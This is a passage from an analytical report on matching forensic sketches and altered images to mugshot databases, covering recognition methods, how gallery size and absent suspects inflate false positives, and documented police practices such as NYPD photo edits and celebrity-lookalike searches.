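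A police force could avoid the direct harm by keeping the original network for photographs and using the fine-tuned one only for sketches. It would then have to store two embeddings of every mugshot, one from each network.

Even then, the network may have learned to match a drawing to a particular photograph instead of to a person, because each generated sketch copies the outlines of the photograph it is paired with. This would help on WildSketch, where the drawings also follow the photographs closely, and could explain why the network became so bad at matching two different photographs of one person. In a police search, the mugshot is always a different view from the one the witness had. Researchers could test for this problem by searching with the same sketches in a gallery that holds other photographs of the same people.

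*Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2026) describes xEdgeFace, a network adapted to match photographs with infrared and thermal images. Its developers retrained only the early layers and the layers that rescale the numbers passing through the network. They used the original network as a teacher to help the new version stay accurate on photographs. The same approach might work for sketches, but success with infrared images doesn't guarantee it, because infrared cameras record a face's true proportions and a sketch may not.

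### Adding generated sketches to real ones

Liu and colleagues faced a similar problem of forgetting when they built the SketchUnified-BioID benchmark. They trained one network to match drawings of whole people and drawings of faces, one task after the other. For each person in the first task, they stored one sketch and one photograph that the network classified with little uncertainty. While learning the second task, the network alternated between new examples and stored ones. When the second task was matching faces from CUFSF, the rank-1 rate for whole-person drawings was 31.7% with the stored examples and 25.3% without them.

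One study trained a network on generated face sketches that were simpler than those of CLIP4Sketch. It used ordinary image processing to turn about 200,000 photographs of some 10,000 celebrities into pencil-like drawings. The training data also included real sketches, and the test data contained only real ones. The network ranked the right person first for 94.2% of the CUFSF sketches and 85.7% of the viewed sketches in IIIT-D.

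In a separate comparison, adding the generated sketches raised the IIIT-D rate from 67.1% to 82.1%. The percentages fit a test of 140 people, which would mean the network found 21 more of them. That gain is much larger than CLIP4Sketch's on its 72 people from IIIT-D, but it has two likely explanations besides better sketches. The network had already trained on other drawings from IIIT-D, all by the same artist. It was also built on CLIP, which is not a specialised face-recognition network, so it may have learned as much from 10,000 new faces as from seeing them drawn. Training on the celebrity photographs without the sketches would have separated the effect of the new faces from that of the drawings.

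Liu and colleagues also trained the network to make its sketch embeddings, taken as a group, resemble its photograph embeddings. *Mind the Gap* warns that this kind of training can remove information about identity along with the differences between drawings and photographs. In the extreme case, a network could give every image the same embedding, which would make the two groups match perfectly but make it impossible to tell people apart.

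The alternative in *Mind the Gap*, MarrNet, uses image generation only during training. The network learns to redraw each sketch as a photograph and each photograph as a sketch, and to reproduce each original image. Both tasks require it to keep enough detail about the face. The developers then remove the image-generating parts and search with the rest of the network, so officers never see a generated face. MarrNet beat other methods by more than ten percentage points when disguises or other objects covered part of the face.

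### Turning the sketch into a photograph

The second approach uses software to turn the sketch into a realistic face, which police could search with as if it were a photograph. The photo-recognition network stays the same. *Convolutional Sketch Inversion* (Güçlütürk, Güçlü and colleagues, 2016) reported the most impressive early figures. The researchers trained networks on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs and sketches that software had computed from them, then tried to identify people among more than 11,000 other photographs.

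| Type of computed sketch | Identified from the sketch | Identified from the generated photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 81.1% | 99.8% |
| Colour | 2.4% | 82.3% |
| Grey | 1.4% | 73.8% |

These are results for drawings that contain no human error. To make a line sketch, the software converts the photograph to grey, blurs an inverted copy and blends the two with an operation called colour dodge. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the usual form of this operation amounts to:

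sketch value = grey value / average grey value nearby

In an area that averages 0.5, a pixel of 0.4 becomes 0.8, a light grey, and a pixel of 0.5 becomes 1, the white of the paper. Every value in the sketch follows from the photograph by a fixed rule. The network learns to reverse that rule, but no such rule links an offender's face to what a witness remembers of it.

The researchers also tested the line network on 18 of the hand-drawn viewed sketches in CUFS. The correlation between the generated and real photographs (1 would be a perfect linear match) averaged 0.67, compared with 0.93 for the computed sketches. For the six sketches from one of the three photograph collections in CUFS, it was 0.41. This seems considerably worse, although Güçlütürk and colleagues say the network handled hand-drawn sketches almost as well as computed ones. They do not report how many of the 18 people could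 be identified.

### IdentiFace: a face built from several clues

*IdentiFace* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a newer system by a different team from the one behind SketchUnified-BioID, combines a simple drawing with a written description and a tiny image such as a surveillance camera might provide. A diffusion model generates a face from all three. The system then searches a database and shows the witness the generated face next to the real face that matches it best. The witness can stop, undo the last step, or keep the result and mark an area to change.

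To train the model to preserve identity, the researchers added a penalty based on how similar AdaFace finds the generated face and the real one:

penalty = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (0.385 − similarity)))

Two faces count as the same person if their AdaFace similarity is above 0.385. The penalty is about 0.86 at a similarity of 0.2 and about 0.10 at 0.6, so training concentrates on faces that are still below the threshold.

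The large-scale tests involved no witnesses. Software made the drawing from a photograph of the person to be found and shrank the same photograph to 8 by 8 pixels to make the camera image. A vision-language model wrote the description from the same photograph. The table shows how often the right person ranked first in tests on about 1,800 celebrity photographs, when the system generated one face and made no later changes.

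| Information given to the generator | Right person first |
|---|---|
| Description | 0.6% |
| Description and tiny image | 1.3% |
| Description and computed drawing | 53.3% |
| All three | 66.4% |

The first row comes from a general image generator not retrained for this task, so it probably understates how well a description alone can work. Even so, nearly all the success depended on the drawing, which software had made from the correct photograph. Police who have only a witness's words would get results closer to the first row than to the last.

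Repeated changes raised the rate from 66.5% to 83.7%, and from 69.6% to 85.1% on a second set of photographs. But the witness was simulated, and after each change the software measured the new face's similarity to the true face. It undid any change that both lowered the similarity and left the match wrong. Real witnesses can't make this check because they can only compare the new face with their memory.

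The researchers also relied too heavily on AdaFace, using it to compute the training penalty, guide the simulated witness and score the result. When they used a second recognition network, SFace, repeated changes raised the rate on the celebrity photographs from 65.6% to 72.8%, a gain of 7 points, compared with 17 with AdaFace. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from changes that raised AdaFace's scores without making the faces better likenesses.

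The researchers then asked eight volunteers to use the system to find six people in a database of about 18,200 photographs, with up to 20 minutes for each attempt. The volunteers succeeded in 20 of 24 attempts, but the target's photograph was in view throughout. The trial shows that people can steer the software towards a face they are looking at, but it did not test how well they could do so from memory.

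All four failures involved the same two targets, and for each target the search kept returning the same wrong face. The volunteers could see that it was wrong, but a witness might not. If the database repeatedly shows someone who looks somewhat like the offender, the witness may start to remember that person's face and adjust the picture to match it. The next search would then return the same stranger with a higher score, which could look like confirmation. Ouyang and colleagues' proposal to refine a sketch using retrieved photographs carries the same risk, and IdentiFace shows the witness retrieved faces in every round.

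### Which details came from the witness

A generated photographic face has to show details that a pencil sketch can leave out, such as eye colour, even if the witness never mentioned them. Güçlütürk and colleagues found that their line network often got skin and hair colour right although the line sketches had no colour. They suggest that it had learned which colours tend to go with the facial features of different ethnic groups. In a criminal case, the software would be guessing a suspect's skin colour from the shape of the face, and that guess could influence both the search and the officer who reviews the candidates.

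Asking the witness whether the finished face looks right is a weak check, because the face is detailed and plausible and the witness may accept features they never noticed. It would be safer to ask about eye colour, skin tone and facial marks before showing any generated image, and to record which answers were "I don't know". IdentiFace could support such a record because it ties each change after the first image to a marked area and a piece of text. The first image is harder to check because the software fills in the whole face at once.

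Text does not give full control over the details either. In *TeLL-Me what you can't see*, Cavasin, Biasetton and colleagues (2025) generated new pictures of wanted and missing people from existing photographs, for example to show how they might have aged. When the instructions mentioned the eyes or nose, the generator tended to produce a close-up of that feature. Instructions that gave only sex, age, ethnic group and hair produced more faithful pictures. The researchers also warn that generated images may not match the person sought.

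Investigators could find some of the invented details by generating several faces from the same sketch, each from different random noise. If 11 of 20 faces have brown eyes and nine have blue, the sketch evidently does not determine eye colour, and nobody should treat the generated eye colour as evidence. Investigators could also run a separate search with each of the 20 faces. A candidate's high ranking depends less on random details if it occurs in 18 of the searches than if it occurs in only two.

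This check would miss errors that the generator makes every time. If its training pictures link a certain nose shape with dark skin, all 20 faces may have dark skin, and their agreement would be misleading. The witness's original account is the only way to settle such a detail, and sometimes it is not enough. Neither the 2016 study nor the IdentiFace study tested a method for separating what the witness reported from what the software added.

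### Asking a language model to compare two faces

The third approach starts from broadly trained models. A multimodal large language model can answer questions about pictures as well as text, so it might recognise a face in an unfamiliar kind of image without further training. In January 2026, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues tested nine such models on photographs paired with infrared or thermal images. They prompted each model to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the two faces belonged to the same person.

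Each comparison used 1,000 same-person pairs and 1,000 different-person pairs. The table gives true accept rates at a false accept rate of 1% on a dataset of 51 people. EdgeFace is a small network trained only on photographs, and xEdgeFace is a version adapted to other kinds of image.

| Photograph compared with | Best language model | EdgeFace | xEdgeFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-infrared image | 85.7% | 100% | 100% |
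| Short-wave infrared image | 14.7% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Thermal image | 9.4% | 30.3% | 82.0% |

The language models did best on near-infrared images, which look much like grey photographs. On a second near-infrared dataset, however, their best result was 35.1%, compared with 99.8% for EdgeFace. One model did worse on both kinds of infrared image when it was shown an example of a matching pair and a non-matching pair before each question, but its true accept rate on thermal images rose from 4.0% to 13.2%.

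Part of the problem may be that these models give much coarser scores than embeddings do. The smallest Gemma model had a true accept rate of 0% on near-infrared pairs, even though its equal error rate of 17.4% was far better than guessing. This can happen when a model keeps giving the same few round numbers. If it answers 95 for most matching pairs but also for 5% of non-matching ones, a threshold of 95 accepts too many non-matching pairs, and any higher threshold accepts no pairs.

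The study included no sketches and tested only open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The researchers excluded commercial models to avoid sending biometric data to another company. The results are a reason not to assume that a general model can match faces, but they do not show how well the strongest current models would match a sketch to a photograph. This would be simple to test on existing datasets, although some of the celebrity photographs might have been in a model's training data.

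### Searching with written descriptions

A language model can also help without judging the match. González-Gazapo, Morales-González and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Modality Gap in Forensic Image Retrieval*, had multimodal models describe each composite and each gallery photograph in words. A separate text network turned the descriptions into embeddings. The system then multiplied the similarity of the descriptions by the similarity of the faces:

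combined score = text similarity × face similarity

Suppose the right man has a face similarity of 0.60 and a stranger has 0.65, so the stranger ranks first on faces alone. If their text similarities are 0.9 and 0.7, multiplying the two similarities gives the right man 0.54 and the stranger 0.455, and the right man ranks first. But if the model misdescribes the right man and his text similarity falls to 0.6, his combined score is 0.36 and the stranger still ranks first.

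González-Gazapo and colleagues tested this on EFIT-V composites of 300 people from the UoM-SGFS database. They used a network trained on photos with ArcFace and did not fine-tune it on sketches.

| Candidates counted | Faces alone | With the best descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 23.0% | 25.3% |
| First 10 | 61.5% | 66.0% |
| First 20 | 74.8% | 76.2% |
| First 50 | 86.5% | 89.0% |

With the descriptions, about seven more people ranked first and 13 or 14 more ranked in the top ten. The researchers tried several models and three ways of asking for a description, and only one combination gave a statistically significant improvement in overall ranking. Another combination lowered the rank-1 rate to 21.0%. The best combination may do worse on new composites, because the researchers picked it after seeing the results.

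The method worked much better for tattoos, with the best combination ranking the right photograph first for 64.9% of sketches. A few words can distinguish a tattoo of an anchor or a name from most other tattoos. Faces all have the same parts, and the small differences that identify someone are hard to put into words, which also limits what a witness can tell an artist.

Another reason to expect little from these descriptions is that the model wrote them from the composite, so they contain nothing about the offender that the composite lacks. A witness's own words could add details such as a scar that the operator could not reproduce. The researchers tested human descriptions only for tattoos, using searches based on text alone. Three trained forensic experts wrote the descriptions, rather than frightened witnesses. At best, the right tattoo ranked first about 43% of the time, but one expert's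 descriptions did significantly worse than another's in all 15 comparisons. Results depended more on who wrote the description than on which model was used.

Models make mistakes even with clear photographs. Cavasin and colleagues asked two models to report the sex, age, ethnic group, hair colour, eye colour, height and weight of people on wanted and missing-person posters. The models scored 84.4% and 82.8% against the official details, with half marks for near misses such as "brown" for black hair. The errors may be concentrated in height and weight, which are hard to judge from a portrait, but a wrong ethnic group or age could push the right person well down a list of possible matches.

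González-Gazapo and colleagues advise against using the system alone to identify a face and say investigators should treat its output as a shortlist. They expect sketches drawn from memory to be harder to match, and suggest that descriptions would then be more useful because the drawing would be less reliable. That may be true for a tattoo, but it seems doubtful for a face when the description comes from the same faulty drawing.

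### SPOT-Face: good ranking with unreliable scores

*SPOT-Face* (2026), which does not use a large general model, divides each picture into about 300 patches of similar neighbouring pixels and treats the patches as connected points in a graph. Cross-attention adjusts the description of each sketch patch using information from the photograph's patches. Optimal transport looks for the pairing of the two sets of patches with the smallest total distance, where the distance between two patches is 1 minus their cosine similarity (a similarity of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.1).

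The researchers used 188 viewed sketches from CUFS and reported a rank-1 rate of 88.4%. Other methods had reached 100% on viewed sketches ten years earlier, so this is not an advance in accuracy. A simpler version of the method scored 83.4%, and cross-attention accounts for the whole gain. Adding only optimal transport, which the method is named after, left the rate at 83.4%.

It is also unclear how many people the 88.4% score covers. The researchers set aside a tenth of the data for testing, or about 19 people, but no whole number out of 19 gives 88.4%. The figure may be an average over several runs, or the test may have included more people.

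A second measure, the area under the ROC curve, matters more for police. It is the chance that a randomly chosen matching pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-matching pair, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. SPOT-Face usually ranked the right person first on sketches, but its area under the curve was only 0.65. When the same researchers matched X-rays of skulls to faces, the area was 0.92, but the right person came first only half the time.

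The two measures can disagree because ranking compares candidates for one sketch at a time, while the area compares scores across all sketches. Like Galea and Farrugia's network, SPOT-Face is trained with triplet loss, which rewards correct ranking without making a single threshold reliable. The researchers say they designed the system to rank candidates, not to verify matches. With scores like these, police could not tell from the top candidate's score whether the person they want is in the database.

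## What gallery size and absent suspects do to a reported score

A sketch benchmark usually has a small gallery that includes everyone the test searches for, while a police database is much larger and may hold no photograph of the offender. Simple probability shows how much each difference matters.

### How the rank grows with the gallery

Suppose that a share q of other people resemble a sketch more than the right person's photograph does. In a gallery with N photographs of other people, an average of qN will rank above the right one, so:

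expected rank = 1 + qN

If q is 1%, the right photograph should rank about 18th among the 1,670 others in the gallery that Galea and Farrugia searched, and 6,401st among the 640,000 in NIST's 2014 sketch test, even though the sketch and the software are equally good in both cases. An officer who checks the top 100 candidates would almost certainly see the right person with the smaller gallery and almost certainly miss them with the larger one.

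A list of the 100 closest matches covers 6% of a gallery of 1,671 photographs but only 0.016% of one of 640,000. To make the list in the smaller gallery, the right photograph has to match the sketch better than about 94% of the others do. In the larger gallery, no more than about one in 6,500 of the others can be a closer match. A photograph that only just met that standard would have a 77% chance of ranking first in the smaller gallery. The rank-1 rate from a small gallery is therefore a better guide than the rank-100 rate to the results of a top-100 search of a large database, though even the rank-1 rate is probably too high.

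### What tests with larger galleries found

The formula applies to one sketch at a time, and q varies widely from one image to another. If q were the same for every image, the chance of the right person ranking first would be (1 − q)ᴺ, which falls very quickly as the gallery grows. Tests on photographs show a much slower decline. *Fast Matching by 2 Lines of Code for Large Scale Face Recognition* (2013) added 200,000 photographs to a gallery of 1,196. In one of the two tests with the largest drops, the rank-1 rate fell from 93.4% to 89.9%. A constant q that fitted the first rate would have predicted almost zero for the second. Most of the search photographs must have had almost no strangers ranked above the right person, while a few had many.

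q varies among composites in the same way. In the tests by Han and colleagues, the commercial system's top-100 rate was 52.0% with the smaller gallery and 22.8% with the larger one. If every composite had the same q, each rate would have been close to 0% or 100%.

A rule based on the logarithm of gallery size fits photo searches better. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Vareto and colleagues with galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people. The rank-1 rate fell roughly in line with the logarithm, dropping by about the same number of percentage points each time the gallery doubled. Han and colleagues' own method lost about four points per doubling. If that continued, its top-100 rate would fall from 77.2% with 10,123 mugshots to about 52% with 640,000, but this forecast is weak because it is based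 on only two results.

Sketch researchers could measure how much accuracy falls as galleries grow by running the same sketches against galleries of several sizes. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* fits a curve to results of this kind and uses it to forecast accuracy in larger populations. One of its examples is a face-recognition test with a million faces.

A large gallery reduces accuracy very little when the photographs are good. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, compared mugshots with other mugshots and found that the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in little more than 0.1% of searches, even with 12 million people in the gallery. A large gallery becomes a problem when the probe is a poor likeness.

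### Suspects who are not in the database

All these rates assume that the person sought is in the gallery. If only 30% of suspects are in it, a top-100 rate of 93% puts the right person on the list in 28% of searches. A hundred such searches would give officers 10,000 faces to check, of which 28 would be correct matches.

The other 72 lists would look no different, because a search without a threshold always returns someone.

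With a threshold, the chance that a returned candidate is right depends on three numbers:

chance that a candidate is right = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

- p is the share of suspects who are in the gallery.
- m is the false negative identification rate.
- f is the false positive identification rate.

The fine-tuned network in *CLIP4Sketch* had a false negative rate of 33% and a false positive rate of 2% with 10,000 mugshots. If 30% of suspects are in the gallery, 20.1% of searches return the right person (0.3 × 0.67) and 1.4% return a stranger (0.7 × 0.02), so about 93% of the candidates returned are correct (0.201 / 0.215). If only 5% of suspects are in the gallery, 64% of the candidates are correct.

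Nobody knows how often the offender in a sketch search is actually in the gallery. It depends on how many offenders police have arrested before, which differs between crimes and places. A force could estimate it from solved cases, but those may not be typical. The error rates are also too low, since artists had drawn most of the test sketches over the photographs.

### How false positives grow

Each extra photograph is another chance for a stranger to score above the threshold. If the comparisons are independent and the threshold stays the same, a gallery c times as large has a false positive rate of:

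new rate = 1 − (1 − f)ᶜ

If the gallery grows from 10,000 photographs to 640,000, c is 64, and 1 − 0.98⁶⁴ is about 73%. The table shows what this would mean for 1,000 searches.

| Photographs in gallery | Suspects in gallery | Right candidates | Wrong candidates | Chance that a candidate is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30% | 201 | 14 | 93% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 34 | 19 | 64% |
| 640,000 | 30% | 201 | 508 | 28% |
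| 640,000 | 5% | 34 | 689 | 5% |

The UK Police National Database is larger still. Police can search about 19 million custody photographs in it, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on its search software. At that size, the formula implies that practically every search for someone who isn't in the database would return a false positive.

A 2% false positive rate in searches of 10,000 photographs amounts to one false match in about 500,000 comparisons. Grother and colleagues calculated a rate of about one in 5 billion for leading photo algorithms at a strict threshold. The sketch system made false matches roughly 10,000 times as often and still missed a third of the people it should have found.

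Published work supports the idea behind the formula better than it supports the exact figures. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019) found that the equal error rate, which comes from comparing pairs of images, stayed stable as the gallery grew, but keeping the rank-1 rate steady took more and more information about each face. This is what one would expect if a larger gallery adds comparisons without making each one less accurate. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) uses a simpler version of the rule, in which ten times as many photographs give ten times as many false positives. That works only while the rate is small, since 64 times 2% would be 128%. The laboratory used the rule to convert results from 180,000 photographs to smaller galleries but did not test it.

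A larger gallery may also make the wrong candidates more convincing. Argueta and colleagues searched galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 mugshots for men who were not in them. The average cosine similarity of the top-ranked stranger rose from 0.18 to 0.25 and then to 0.41. The researchers put each stranger in a photo line-up and showed it to students who had just studied pictures of the man sought. The students picked the stranger in 8% of line-ups when he came from the smallest gallery, 9% when he came from the middle one and 20% when he came from the largest.

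Gallery size may not explain the whole increase in similarity. The searches covered only eight men, and the largest gallery came from a different release of the mugshot dataset. Similarity rose more when the gallery grew about fivefold, from 5,000 to 24,000 photographs, than when it grew tenfold, from 500 to 5,000. Differences between the releases could account for some of that larger rise.

### Where the calculation is too simple

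Independence is the most doubtful assumption, because a sketch of an ordinary face may resemble hundreds of people, while a sketch of an unusual one resembles nobody in the gallery. If one sketch in ten caused all the false positives, at a rate of 20% with 10,000 photographs, the overall rate would still be 2%. With 640,000 photographs, those ordinary-looking sketches would return a stranger practically every time and the others never would, so the overall rate would be 10% instead of 73%. If 30% of suspects were in the gallery, a returned candidate would then be the suspect 74% of the time.

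Differences between sketches can only lower the false positive rate below 73%, so the calculation is pessimistic on this point. *CLIP4Sketch* reports results for only one gallery size, so the true rate is unknown.

The other two simplifications make the result look too good. One is the assumption that misses stay at 33% as the gallery grows. In a larger gallery, more strangers can rank above the right person. Grother and colleagues found that misses rise only slowly with gallery size for photographs, but the tests by Han and colleagues suggest a steeper rise for composites.

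The formula also assumes one candidate per search and counts wrong candidates only when the suspect is absent. A search can also return a stranger when the suspect is enrolled, and *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images* counts that error as a false positive. In the example, the system misses 99 of the 300 enrolled suspects. With 640,000 photographs, about 72 of those 99 searches would return a stranger instead, lowering the chance that a candidate is right from 28% to 26%. That chance would fall further if strangers outranked some of the 201 suspects the system finds.

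### Raising the threshold

A police force could avoid a 73% false positive rate by raising the threshold as its gallery grows. Grother and colleagues note that some algorithms adjust their scores for gallery size automatically. Returning to a 2% false positive rate with 640,000 photographs would require a false match rate of about one in 32 million comparisons.

Allowing fewer false positives means missing more suspects. Even with mugshots, when Grother and colleagues allowed false positives in only one in 1,000 searches of 12 million people, the two best algorithms missed 3% to 5% of the enrolled people they searched for. Nearly all the other algorithms missed more than 8%. Searches with sketches would probably miss far more, because the scores of right and wrong matches overlap more.

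Police have resisted this trade-off in photo searches. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British police chiefs ordered a higher threshold for the Police National Database in 2024 to reduce demographic bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained of fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the next month. The figures don't show how many of the lost matches were correct, so they don't measure the effect on the number of offenders found.

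A threshold chosen for clear images can also fail on poor ones. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, set a threshold of 0.495 using good mugshots, then searched with copies reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. The system accepted fewer than 2% of the people who were enrolled. The best threshold for those images was about 0.32. Image quality affected the best threshold much more than gallery size did. Sketches vary in quality too, so one threshold is unlikely to suit them all.

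### Filtering the gallery

Filtering by age, race and sex reduces the number of comparisons. If a filter keeps a fifth of the 640,000 photographs and removes lookalikes in the same proportion, the false positive rate falls from 73% to 23%. With 30% of suspects in the gallery, the chance that a candidate is right doubles from 28% to 56%. If the witness's description is wrong in one case in five, the filter removes some offenders and that chance rises only to about 48%.

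But the lookalikes may nearly all be in the part of the gallery that the filter keeps. According to Argueta and colleagues, doubling the number of men in a gallery makes searches for men less accurate but hardly affects searches for women. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) report in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* that photo systems rarely rank someone from another demographic group first. In the extreme case, where the filter removes no lookalikes, the false positive rate stays at 73%. The chance that a candidate is right is then about 23%, lower than without a filter, because some descriptions are mistaken.

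Sketches probably fall between these extremes. Filtering roughly doubled FaceSketchID's success, so many of the strangers who outranked the right person must not have fit the description. A newer network better at recognising sex and age from a drawing would gain less from filtering.

### Checking for absence without a threshold

Pangelinan and colleagues tested a way to tell, without using scores, when a suspect is not in the gallery. They ran each search with ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and accepted the top-ranked person only if all ten networks ranked that person first. The idea is that different networks should rank the right person first when that person is in the gallery, but rank different strangers first when that person is absent.

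With the 14-by-14-pixel images and 12,500 people in the gallery, the agreement method accepted 33% of enrolled people and 1.6% of absent ones. The best possible threshold accepted 64% of enrolled people and 35% of absent ones. If 30% of suspects were enrolled, candidates from the agreement method would be right almost 90% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for the threshold. But the agreement method would miss two thirds of the enrolled suspects.

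Bhatta and colleagues check the top match using other photographs of the same person. If that person is the right one, their other photographs should also rank near the top. If the match depends on a chance similarity, such as a beard or expression, the other photographs should rank much lower. The method needs at least four photographs of the person, which a police database won't always have.

Neither study included sketches. Blurring a photograph removes detail, but a witness's mistake can make a sketch look like someone else. All ten networks might then return the same stranger, and that stranger's other mugshots might also rank highly.

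## Police records: sketches and altered images used as search images

Laboratory tests can estimate how often a sketch search would succeed, but they can't show whether police run such searches or how they use the results. Much of the public evidence on police practice comes from a 2019 study by the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown University's law school.

The center sued the New York Police Department (NYPD) for its face-recognition records, and lawyers and students from the law school obtained thousands of pages. The researchers also collected brochures, user guides and training slides from other agencies, took notes at a 2018 talk by an NYPD detective and interviewed public defenders in six places. Some of the material came from the American Civil Liberties Union, whose branches in three states had requested records about Amazon's sales to police, according to its *Amazon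 Teams Up With Government to Deploy Dangerous New Facial Recognition Technology* (2018).

Documents such as training slides are good evidence of what an agency allowed and taught its officers, but weak evidence of how often officers searched with sketches or altered images, because the documents don't record individual searches.

### Departments and vendors that promoted sketch searches

The Georgetown researchers found that at least six American police departments permitted or encouraged sketch searches. The Maricopa County Sheriff's Office in Arizona told its officers in a brochure that they could search effectively with "suspect sketches and even forensic busts". A presentation about the system in Washington County, Oregon, included an artist's drawing as a "Real World Example". The researchers found only signs that a Maryland state agency and a regional system in Northern Virginia might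 accept sketches.

In 2011, a working group of 15 state and federal agencies wrote in a privacy assessment that police should be allowed to identify suspects from artists' sketches.

Vendors also encouraged police to search with sketches. Amazon promoted the Washington County example in its slides. Cognitec advertised its software for identifying people in sketches, although its FaceVACS program found only about three of 75 people from forensic sketches in the 2013 Michigan State test. Vigilant Solutions sold tools for turning an artist's drawing into a "proxy image", a stand-in for a photograph that face-recognition software could process more easily than the drawing.

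Some agencies doubted that searching with sketches worked. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department warned in its user guide that composite drawings would have "marginal success" because they lack precise features, and told officers to use a photograph of a real person. Tom Markiewicz, the NYPD detective whose talk the researchers attended, said his unit had tried sketches and that they "do not work". The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, which supplied the mugshots for the FaceSketchID test, said in 2013 that success with sketches was "doubtful" on its system but still permitted them.

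None of the three agencies gave figures. Their opinions agree with the laboratory results of the time, but newer software might do better.

### A test case in Washington County

Washington County's sheriff's office began using Rekognition, Amazon's image-recognition software, in late 2017. Washington Post journalists later spent two days with the office's deputies for a report that appears in the Daily Herald as *How Amazon's facial-recognition technology is supercharging local police*. Deputies could search more than 300,000 mugshots and ran over 1,000 face searches in a year. They could also search with black-and-white police sketches, and said that in one test case a sketch search pointed to a man they already suspected.

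This is the closest thing to a documented success, and it was probably not luck. Five photographs picked at random from 300,000 would include a particular one only once in 60,000 tries. But the deputies did not say how many other sketches they had tested or whether the man was guilty. The match would also be stronger evidence if they already suspected him for an independent reason, such as fingerprints at the scene, than if a caller had named him because he looked like the sketch. In that second case, the software would only have found the same resemblance the caller did.

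The county's search page made weak matches hard to recognise. Chris Adzima, the analyst who built it, removed the similarity scores and set it to return five results every time. He said that when a search returned nothing, deputies wondered whether they had done something wrong. Amazon told the Post that sketches did not break its rules, but that it expected reviewers to pay close attention to the confidence of the matches, which the deputies could not do without the scores.

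### Why a reviewer cannot correct a bad sketch

Police departments rely on human reviewers to reject wrong candidates. The NYPD's current policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), requires reviewers to compare features such as the eyes, ears, chin, hairline, scars and tattoos. With a clear photograph, a difference in ear shape can rule out a candidate.

When a candidate's photograph differs from a sketch, the reviewer cannot tell whether the candidate is the wrong person or the drawing is inaccurate. A witness may not remember the offender's jaw, but the artist has to draw one anyway. A candidate with a different jaw may still be the offender, and one with a matching jaw may only resemble the artist's guess. Artists also have to interpret witnesses' descriptions, such as "bug eyes".

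The Georgetown researchers recommend that two analysts work independently and that police follow up a candidate only if both choose that candidate. This can catch a careless comparison of photographs, but it is less useful for a sketch because errors in the drawing may mislead both analysts.

The artist's interview notes might help more. If they record that the witness clearly remembered a scar but not the jaw, the reviewer can give weight to the scar and ignore the jaw. But the reviewer would still be relying on the witness's memory, which police need to check. Evidence unrelated to the candidate's appearance, such as fingerprints or phone records, is a much stronger check.

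### Celebrity lookalikes

In April 2017, a camera in a New York pharmacy recorded a man reportedly stealing beer. His face was blurred and partly hidden in the footage, and the NYPD's search returned no useful candidates. A detective thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so detectives searched with a clear picture of Harrelson. They picked someone from the candidate list, and officers eventually arrested that man for petty theft. The NYPD also searched with a photograph of a New York Knicks basketball player to look for a man wanted for assault.

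A search like this finds people who resemble the celebrity, and they may not resemble the suspect. Suppose that the suspect's embedding is (1, 0), the actor's is (0.8, 0.6) and a stranger's is (0.28, 0.96). The cosine similarities are:

- Suspect and actor: 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.80
- Actor and stranger: 0.8 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.96 = 0.80
- Suspect and stranger: 1 × 0.28 + 0 × 0.96 = 0.28

The stranger looks as much like the actor as the suspect does, but hardly looks like the suspect. The software would rank him highly because it has no information about the suspect.

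In one respect, the Harrelson search was safer than a sketch search. The detectives still had the poor camera image of the suspect, and they compared the candidates with that rather than with the actor. Police who search with a sketch usually have no such image.

### Pasted and invented features

NYPD detectives also edited photographs of suspects before searching. According to the records and presentations that Georgetown collected, they:

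- replaced an open mouth with closed lips from a picture found by searching Google for "Black Male Model"
- pasted open eyes over closed ones
- copied the visible half of a face and flipped it to make the other half
- merged photographs of two people who looked alike into one "virtual probe"
- used a copying tool to create a missing left cheek and chin

The NYPD and other agencies also used 3D modelling software to turn a face towards the camera. The software estimated the hidden parts from the visible ones and from the measurements of an average face.

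These edits can change the candidate list without making it more accurate. In one NYPD example, a photograph of a suspect looking sideways returned no leads, but detectives got a possible match after replacing his eyes in the image with a pair that faced the camera. The edit may have helped the software process a face it had handled badly, or it may have moved the face's embedding closer to a stranger's. The example does not show which happened, because the result was only a possible match.

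The similarity score does not reveal the problem either, because the software compares the whole picture, including the pasted parts. The Georgetown researchers point out that a photograph might show only 60% of a suspect's face and still produce a 95% match score.

One recommendation is to compare candidates with the original photograph, keep every edited version and give all of them to the defence. This would work well for edited photographs, but a sketch has no original photograph. The closest equivalent is the record of the witness's interview.

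### Faces predicted from DNA

Police have also searched with a face generated from DNA instead of a witness's description. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reports that a California police force sent DNA from a crime scene to the company Parabon NanoLabs, which produced a picture of what the person might look like. The police then put the picture into face-recognition software to build a list of suspects.

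A DNA prediction does not rely on a witness's memory or description, but it has other serious problems. DNA can give useful clues to ancestry and to eye and hair colour, but the shape of a face is much harder to predict. DNA also does not show scars, a broken nose or a recent change in weight. The picture must still show a complete face, so much of it may be typical of people with similar ancestry rather than specific to the offender. A search could then return many strangers from the same ethnic group.

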